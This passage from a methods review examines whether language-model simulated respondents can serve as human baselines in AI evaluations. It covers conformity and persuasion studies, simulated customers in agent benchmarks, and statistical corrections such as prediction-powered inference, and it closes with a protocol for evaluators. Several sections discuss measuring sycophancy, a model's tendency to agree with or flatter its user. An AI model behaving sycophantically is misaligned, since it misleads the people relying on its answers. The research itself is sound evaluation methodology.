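Most of the evidence so far comes from models that answer or grade questions. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested models in the role of a person under pressure to change their opinion, which is closer to a conformity test. They took 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post a view, invite counterarguments and mark the replies that changed their mind. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models played the original poster and decided whether each reply changed their view.

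The models' kappa with the real posters was between 0.08 and 0.18, which is barely better than chance. They agreed with each other considerably more, so they shared many errors about which arguments persuade people. They did not share an error in the overall rate of persuasion. Since half of the replies had succeeded, the true rate in this dataset is 50%, and the reported errors imply the rate for each model:

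| Model playing the poster | Implied persuasion rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | +30 points |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50% | 0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 33% | −17 points |

If an evaluator tested Gemini with GLM as the simulated baseline, they would measure a gap of 47 points when the true gap is 30. With MiniMax as the baseline, they would measure the correct gap, but MiniMax was wrong about 43% of the individual replies and its two kinds of error happened to cancel out.

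When the models were instead prompted to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight now underestimated how often people were persuaded. Gemini's implied rate fell from 80% to 20%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an error shared by two models is fixed, because it depends partly on the task they are given. The prompts did not describe the posters' backgrounds, and detailed personas might have given different results.

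Simulated opinions can also contain large, specific errors. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) had nine models rate how harmful various claims are to particular groups, answering once as women and once as men. For claims about abortion, the difference between the simulated women's and men's ratings ranged across models from −0.10 to 3.42 points on a six-point scale. A baseline for how much women and men disagree could therefore vary greatly with the choice of model.

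Neumann and colleagues propose checks that need little or no human data. For instance, a model's rating for the average person should lie between its ratings for women and for men. None of the nine models passed all the checks. Such checks can expose an incoherent simulation but would miss an error that shifts every group's answers by the same amount.

The existing figures suggest but don't prove that simulated respondents and tested models both conform less than people do. The models that Soffer and colleagues tested conformed far less often than the people in Asch's experiments. Bose's models conformed even less when the prompt had no persona and did not name the study. If they were used as the baseline, Soffer's models would seem to conform more than people, when in fact they conformed less. But the tasks differed, and one of Bose's models was very sensitive to the prompt.

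### Simulated users in tests of AI agents

The closest applied evidence comes from tests of AI agents, in which language models often play the customer. In τ-bench, a widely used test, a simulated customer might ask an agent to change an order or a flight booking. The agent succeeds if it leaves the company's database in the correct state and gives the customer the required information.

A simulated user has a different function from a simulated baseline. It takes part in the conversation, and the agent's behaviour depends on what it writes. A simulated baseline supplies answers that the evaluator compares with the tested model's, and the two never interact. The error from a simulated user is therefore

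error = agent's success with simulated users − agent's success with real users.

We can't assume that the error would be the same size in a conformity or trust baseline. But both methods rely on the assumption that a language model responds as a person would, and replacing the simulated users with people tests that assumption directly.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent, based on GPT-4o, succeeded on 67.0% of 115 shopping tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the customer, 67.8% and 71.3% with the other two customer models, and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. When agents are tested with different simulated customers, a difference of up to 9 points could therefore come from the customer model rather than the agents' skill.

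The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer on 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. The levels ranged from tasks on which the agent never succeeded with a simulated customer to tasks on which it always did, so its average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With US participants the average was 45.2%, but the gaps were larger at individual difficulty levels. On tasks that the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

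Some of this mismatch may be due to chance, because the difficulty levels were estimated from only five simulated runs per task. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time, and when it does, it will probably do better in a new test. But this problem affects every group of participants equally, so it can't explain why the match was worse for some groups than for others.

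Seshadri and colleagues measured how closely simulated success rates matched human ones by averaging the absolute difference across the difficulty levels. The average difference was 11.7 points for White US speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black US speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 18 to 34, it was 13.0 points for the Standard American English group and 18.9 for both the African American Vernacular English and Indian groups.

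Real and simulated customers also behaved differently. Simulated customers used polite expressions in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for real customers. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with each group and attributed 49% of the failures with simulated customers to the agent alone, compared with 24% of those with real customers. Real customers more often misunderstood their instructions or followed them only partly.

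In a larger comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people, in three batches, to play the customer in 165 shopping and airline tasks, and compared them with 31 simulating models. Simulated customers were more cooperative than people, gave more of their information at the start and complained less when the agent made a mistake. The researchers call this an "easy mode" that raises agents' success rates above those they achieve with people.

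The overall score, from 0 to 100, is the average of six measures. Four describe the conversation, one compares the agent's success rates, and one compares the ratings customers gave afterwards. The best simulating model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Different batches of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, so ordinary variation between people accounts for about 7 of the 24 points by which the model fell short of 100.

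The average hides an important difference between the measures:

| Customer | Communication style (higher is closer to people) | Error in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Another batch of people | 87.4 | 8.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 9.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 11.9 points |
| HumanLike-7B | 35.7 | 22.0 points |

GPT-4o's writing was very unlike a real customer's, but its error in the success rate was almost as small as another group of people's. It could therefore be good enough for estimating how often an agent succeeds but a poor source for claims about how politely or patiently people behave. HumanLike-7B, which its developers had trained to behave more like people, did worse on the success rate than the two general-purpose models. For most model families, general ability was also a poor guide to the overall score.

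The ratings bear most directly on the shared-error problem, because a language model judged an AI agent in place of a person. GPT-5.1's ratings of the agent were higher than real customers' by 55% of the scale's length for human-likeness and 18% for overall quality. An evaluator who used such ratings to estimate public opinion would greatly overestimate how human-like people find the agent.

### Evaluations that report a simulated human baseline

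No published evaluation of conformity, sycophancy, trust or moral choice appears to have used simulated respondents as its human baseline, though some may exist under other names because the method has no standard name. Nobody therefore appears to have directly measured the error that a simulated baseline shares with the tested system, although the concern about it is well supported.

Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, offers alternatives to simulated respondents. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) describes tests that compare a model's answers before and after the user states an opinion. These tests need no human baseline because the model's first answer is the reference, but they can't show whether people would have given in more or less than the model. Other tests compare how often models and people endorse or emotionally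 validate the user. The paper cautions that a gap in these tests may reflect different moral judgements rather than sycophancy.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) comes closest in design. In it, 13 models responded to 4,950 statements of opinion that ended with a request for agreement, once as a generic assistant and once as each of 275 characters. The study compares the characters with the assistant to see how a persona affects sycophancy, and does not present the characters as a human baseline. An evaluator who used them as one would be comparing each model with itself under a different prompt, so the characters and the assistant would share most of their errors.

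Researchers could measure the shared error by giving the same items to people, simulated respondents and the tested model. Taubenfeld and colleagues already have answers from people and models to the same dilemmas, so they would need to add only the simulated respondents. For each dilemma, they could subtract the human rate from the tested model's rate and from the simulated rate, then correlate the two differences across dilemmas. They would have to use different people for the two subtractions, because a human rate based on only 10 people per dilemma contains a lot of random error, and subtracting the same rate twice would make the models' errors look more alike than they are.

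## Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

If the simulating model and the tested model share an error, an evaluator can detect it only by asking people. If a few hundred people answer the same items as the simulated respondents, the evaluator could check the simulation against their answers and, if it passes, rely on it for other tasks. The evaluator could also use the human answers to correct the simulated ones statistically, which is known as calibration.

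### Checking a simulation or correcting it

In the checking approach, which Hullman and colleagues call heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated and human answers agree on some tasks, then treat the two as interchangeable on related ones. For example, some researchers found that models reproduced the main patterns of human behaviour in trust games, and argued that the models could therefore help study human trust more broadly.

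A partial check against human data can easily miss important errors. In the replication project by Cui and colleagues, simulations reproduced most of the main effects found in people. But depending on the model, they also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A researcher who checked only well-established effects would have missed these errors.

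In calibration, the researcher collects human answers to the items under study, measures the simulation's error on them and builds that error into the estimate. This method doesn't assume that the simulation is accurate. Hullman and colleagues accept heuristic validation for exploratory work, such as choosing which experiment to run, but not for confirming a hypothesis. The claim that a chatbot conforms more than people do is confirmatory, so by this standard it needs calibration or a purely human baseline.

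### Why high accuracy is not enough

A simulation can be right about most people, and even about the average, but still give the wrong answer to the evaluator's question. In this invented example, half the population is younger and half is older, and the simulation is right 90% of the time about whether a person conforms.

| Group | True conformity rate | Simulated rate | People simulated correctly |
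|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 30% | 20% | 90% |
| Older people | 44% | 54% | 90% |
| Everyone | 37% | 37% | 90% |
| Difference between age groups | 14 points | 34 points | |

The simulation mislabels some younger conformers as resisting and some older resisters as conforming, and makes no other errors. These errors cancel in the overall rate but add up in the age difference, making it more than twice as large as it should be.

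In a simple regression of an answer on a characteristic Z, such as age group, the bias is

bias = Cov(Z, error) / Var(Z),

where the error is the simulated answer minus the human answer. The bias is zero only if the errors are unrelated to Z. For two groups, it equals the difference between their average errors, here 10 − (−10) = 20 points.

In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed one of the corrections described below. The team later used artificial data to show how badly labelling errors can distort results. Hullman and colleagues report that yes-or-no labels that were 90% accurate produced a bias of roughly 30% in a regression, and that the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

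*Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025), a review of research that analyses predictions as if they were measurements, adds that this practice can make uncertainty look smaller than it is. Ludwig and colleagues therefore hold that simulated answers can be used uncorrected only if there is no training leakage and replacing human answers with simulated ones would not change the averages that determine the final estimate. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who could confirm the second condition would no longer need the simulation.

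### Prediction-powered inference for an average

The best-known correction is prediction-powered inference (PPI), a statistical method from 2023 that combines a small set of real measurements with a large set of predictions. An evaluator needs n people who have answered the item, plus a simulated answer generated from each person's profile. The evaluator also needs simulated answers for a larger set of N other profiles. The estimate of the human average is then

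estimate = human mean − λ × (simulated mean for the n people − simulated mean for the N other profiles).

- **The human mean** is the average answer of the n people. It is unbiased if they are a random sample of the population, but imprecise if n is small.
- **The difference in brackets** compares two simulated averages. Both contain the same bias, so the bias cancels. What remains indicates whether the n people happen to have more or less conformist profiles than the larger set.
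- **The weight λ** (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the simulated answers influence the result. At 0, the estimate is the human mean alone.

Suppose 400 first-time participants take a conformity test and 35% of them conform. The simulated rate is 4% for the same 400 people and 5% for 10,000 other profiles. Both simulated rates are far too low, but the difference between them suggests that these 400 people are slightly less conformist than the population. With λ at 0.43, a value derived below, the estimate is 35 − 0.43 × (4 − 5), or about 35.4%. The simulation's error of about 30 points cancels out in the subtraction, and the simulated answers change the estimate by less than half a point.

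The method assumes that the n people and the N other profiles come from the same population or can be weighted to match it. The simulating model must not have been trained on the human answers used for the correction. For the same reason, an evaluator who tries 20 persona prompts should not use those answers to choose the best one. Both samples must be large enough for the usual approximate confidence intervals. The simulated answers do not have to be accurate, and the method tolerates some training leakage, because the evaluator uses the human sample to measure the resulting error.

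### How the best weight determines the gain

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, give the variance of the estimate for any λ:

variance = λ² × simulated variance / N + variance of (human answer − λ × simulated answer) / n.

The λ that makes this as small as possible is

best λ = r × (human standard deviation / simulated standard deviation) × N / (n + N),

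where r is the correlation between the simulated and human answers of the same people. Inserting it gives

variance = (human variance / n) × (1 − r² × N / (n + N)).

The factor before the bracketed term is the variance of the human mean alone, and the bracketed term is the reduction from adding simulated answers. In the example above, the rates of 37% for people and 5% for the simulation give standard deviations of 0.48 and 0.22. If r is 0.2, the best λ is about 0.43.

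Dividing n by the bracketed term gives the effective sample size, the number of people needed for the same precision without simulation. The table shows it for 400 people and 10,000 simulated answers.

| Correlation (r) | Effective sample size | Margin of error at a 37% conformity rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | ±4.7 points |
| 0.2 | 416 | ±4.6 points |
| 0.3 | 438 | ±4.5 points |
| 0.5 | 527 | ±4.1 points |
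| 0.7 | 756 | ±3.4 points |

The gain from adding simulated answers to the human sample depends on how well the simulation predicts differences between people, not on whether its average is right. A simulation that produces the correct average of 37% but doesn't predict which people will conform adds nothing.

Yet for yes-or-no answers, a large error in the average also limits the correlation between simulated and human answers. If 37% of people conform and only 5% of simulated respondents do, most real conformers must have a simulated counterpart who resists. Even if every simulated conformer matched a real one, r could not exceed 0.30. An evaluator can avoid this limit by replacing the single yes or no with the model's probability of conforming or the average of several runs.

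Setting λ to 1 without checking can make the estimate less precise. If simulated and human answers have equal variance and N is very large, setting λ to 1 improves precision only when r is above 0.5. When r is 0.35, an estimate from 400 people with λ set to 1 is about as precise as an estimate from 308 people without simulated answers.

### Correcting an experimental effect

Many evaluations measure an effect, such as how much a wrong majority raises the share of wrong answers compared with a control condition. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes free software for such experiments. The software can correct each condition separately, using a separate λ for each. This is useful if a simulation predicts people's answers well without group pressure but badly with it.

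The software can also use two simulated answers per profile, one for each condition. If personas that score high in one condition also tend to score high in the other, subtracting one answer from the other removes much of the variation between personas. This reduces the random error in the estimated effect but doubles the number of simulated answers. The software estimates λ on one part of the human data and applies it to the rest, so that chance patterns do not influence both steps.

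Van Loon and Kanopka demonstrate the method on artificial data for 200 people and 1,000 simulated units. The standard error falls from 0.133 to 0.096, roughly the same reduction as doubling the number of people. But they generated the data so that simulated and human answers correlate at about 0.64 to 0.77, much higher than the real applications below suggest.

### Other ways to correct the answers

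Design-based supervised learning, the method that Egami and colleagues developed, starts from the simulated average and subtracts its measured error:

estimate = simulated mean for everyone − (simulated mean for the sampled people − human mean for the sampled people).

With a simple random sample, this is equivalent to PPI with λ set to 1. The method also works when some people are more likely to be sampled than others, as long as the evaluator knows those probabilities. An evaluator could recruit more people from a group that the simulation probably gets wrong. If members of that group have a 20% chance of selection and everyone else has 10%, each of their answers counts half as much as anyone else's in the correction.

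Plug-in correction uses the human sample to learn how the simulation's error depends on a person's characteristics. If the simulated conformity rate is 35 points too low for older people and 29 points too low for younger people, the researcher raises each group's simulated rate by that amount. The corrected rates are accurate only if the researcher has modelled the error accurately.

Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* shows that a correction can fail in A/B tests, which are experiments comparing two versions of a product. A correction that assumed a straight-line relationship between simulated and human outcomes gave an estimate 3.8 standard errors away from the human result. More flexible machine-learning corrections came within sampling error of it. The paper recommends comparing a corrected estimate with human results from past experiments, and not trusting the method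 on new data if they differ significantly. Finding no significant difference is weaker evidence that the method works, because a small human sample may not reveal a real difference.

### Why the gains have been small

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) argue in *The Mixed Subjects Design* that researchers should treat human answers as the standard and simulated answers as potentially informative observations. Hullman and colleagues, who include Broska, report that when this approach was applied to moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%.

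In the formula for an average, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of simulated decisions would raise the effective sample size only to about 11,400.

Krsteski and colleagues tested the method on one question about diet and two about public opinion, with 100 human answers to each. They used four small or inexpensive models and generated the simulated answers in four ways. Without correction, the estimated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the way the answers were generated. After correction with the best λ, the average errors were between 2.8% and 5.4%.

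This is a large improvement over simulation alone, but the average of 100 randomly chosen people has no systematic bias either, so a fairer test is how much precision the simulated answers add. The largest gain was 14%, on the diet question, and the highest average gain for any method was 6.9%. The typical λ was 0.15 for diet and 0.3 and 0.05 for the two opinion questions, so the estimates relied mainly on the human answers. With λ fixed at 1, estimates using the 100 people were only as precise as estimates from 57 to 68 people without simulation.

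Weak predictions explain much of this, because demographic profiles often contain little information about how someone will answer. Chen and colleagues found that political views explain only about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks. A prediction based on political views alone could therefore correlate with the answers at no more than about 0.12, and would raise the effective sample size by less than 2%.

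More detailed profiles might predict better, but the N other profiles would need the same detail. A census provides age and education for large populations, but an evaluator who wanted 10,000 profiles based on two-hour interviews would have to interview 10,000 people, and it would be simpler to give those people the test.

People's inconsistency also limits the gain. In her summary of the research, Jessica Hullman calls the resulting limit on any model's performance the noise ceiling. Suppose people take a test twice, their two scores correlate at 0.5, and the differences are random. A model that perfectly predicted each person's stable tendency would correlate with a single score at √0.5, or about 0.71. With unlimited simulated answers, it could at most double the effective sample size.

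Better statistical methods may recover some of the lost precision. The original PPI, for example, always gave the simulated answers full weight, and a later version made that weight, λ, adjustable. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) applies the later version to a range of simulation methods and chooses a separate λ for each question.

The predictions can also come from conventional statistical models, which predicted individuals better than language models did in the study by D'Ecclesiis and colleagues. An evaluator with past human answers to the same items could train such a model on them and use its predictions in the PPI formula, as long as the correction uses different answers.

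Krsteski and colleagues also examined how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning the simulating model and correcting its output. Errors were lowest with 200 answers for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using more of the answers for fine-tuning improved precision but increased the error. An evaluator who used all the human data for fine-tuning would have none left to measure the remaining error.

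### Calibration corrects towards the people in the sample

Calibration can bring a simulated baseline closer to the wrong population. In the original invented example, first-time participants conform in 37% of trials, an experienced crowd in 25% and simulated respondents in 5%. If the evaluator corrects the simulation using the crowd, the two simulated means are both about 5%, so the estimate is

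25% − λ × (5% − 5%) = 25%

for any λ. The correction has removed the simulation's 32-point error and left the crowd's 12-point error in place. More simulated answers would only narrow the interval around 25%.

Answers that participants copied from a chatbot cause the same problem, because the formula treats every answer in the human sample as correct. If copied answers lower the observed human rate from 37% to 34%, the corrected baseline will also be 34%.

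Correcting an overall average can also make the results for some groups less accurate. Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to a fine-tuned simulation of people's diets. The error fell for six of seven groups but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. They warn that a sparse or unrepresentative human sample can pull minorities' results towards the majority pattern.

Researchers often adjust for unrepresentative samples by weighting the answers. If older people make up 40% of the population but 20% of the sample, each of their answers counts double. Guerdan and colleagues, whose work Hullman and colleagues summarise, combine such weights with a model of how people answer. The combined estimate is valid if either the weights or the model is right, a property statisticians call double robustness.

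Weighting could in principle adjust for experience, but only if the sample includes first-time participants. Suppose 60% of a crowd has done the task before and 40% has not. To represent a population with no experience, each first-time participant gets a weight of 1 / 0.4, or 2.5, and each experienced participant gets a weight of zero. The result is the average of the first-time participants, so weighting can't correct a sample that has none.

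An evaluator might instead estimate how conformity changes with the number of similar studies a person has done, and extend the trend back to zero. This works only if the evaluator assumes the right shape for the trend and if experienced people differ from newcomers only in their experience. Responses to the disease problem suggest that they differ in other ways too, since long-standing Mechanical Turk workers chose the certain option more often than other groups even when they had never seen the problem.

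Weighting is more useful after the evaluator has recruited first-time participants, because it can correct for measured differences between them and the target population, such as differences in age or religion.

### A protocol for an evaluator

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot conforms less than adults who have never taken part in a conformity experiment. The chatbot conforms in 30% of trials, with enough trials to make random error in that figure negligible. The evaluator expects the adults to conform in about 37%.

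1. **Set the target and the sample size.** The evaluator names the population and the smallest difference that would matter, here 7 points. An 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 370 first-time participants, so the evaluator plans for 400.

2. **Write new materials.** They should have the structure of a conformity test without copying the lines, wording or cover story of the published versions. The evaluator keeps them offline until data collection ends, and gives the same items to people, simulated respondents and the chatbot.

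3. **Use the simulation to find problems.** Simulated respondents can reveal missing instructions, ambiguous options and errors in the software before anyone is paid to take the test. The evaluator should not discard an item just because it has little effect on simulated respondents. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which simulations predicted the correct direction for 10 of 12 effects, and both failures involved smaller effects.

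4. **Run a human pilot.** About 100 first-time participants complete the test, and the evaluator generates a simulated answer from each person's profile. These data serve to choose the prompt and estimate r. As a rough guide, van Loon and Kanopka expect a modest improvement in precision when r is above 0.3 and a substantial one above 0.5. With 100 people, however, an estimate of 0.2 has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.38, so the pilot may not settle whether the simulation is useful.

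5. **Decide whether to keep the simulation.** The evaluator compares its cost with the cost of recruiting more people. In the main study, a correlation of 0.2 would make 400 people as informative as 416. At $5 per person, the price in van Loon and Kanopka's example, the simulation saves $80. With a correlation of 0.5, it would save about $635. If writing prompts, running the model and checking the output cost more than the saving, the evaluator should drop the simulation and recruit the extra people.

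6. **Recruit and verify the participants.** The evaluator screens out experienced participants with the blocking and after-task questions described earlier. If a quarter of recruits turn out to know the paradigm, reaching 400 first-time participants takes about 530 people.

7. **Fix the analysis in advance.** Before seeing the main results, the evaluator records the simulation set-up, the method for choosing λ and which estimate will be the main one. The pilot answers that determined the prompt stay out of the correction.

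8. **Report the human result with and without the simulated answers.** The evaluator drops the simulation at this stage if the combined estimate has no smaller variance than the human mean, which is the stopping rule that Krsteski and colleagues suggest. The evaluator also drops it if the simulating model changed during the study and a full rerun is impossible.

With the figures from the earlier example, the human sample alone gives a conformity rate of 35.0%, with an interval from 30.3% to 39.7%. Adding 10,000 simulated answers changes this to 35.4%, with an interval from 30.8% to 40.0%. The chatbot's 30% lies just below both intervals, so the evaluator would reach the same conclusion without the simulation.
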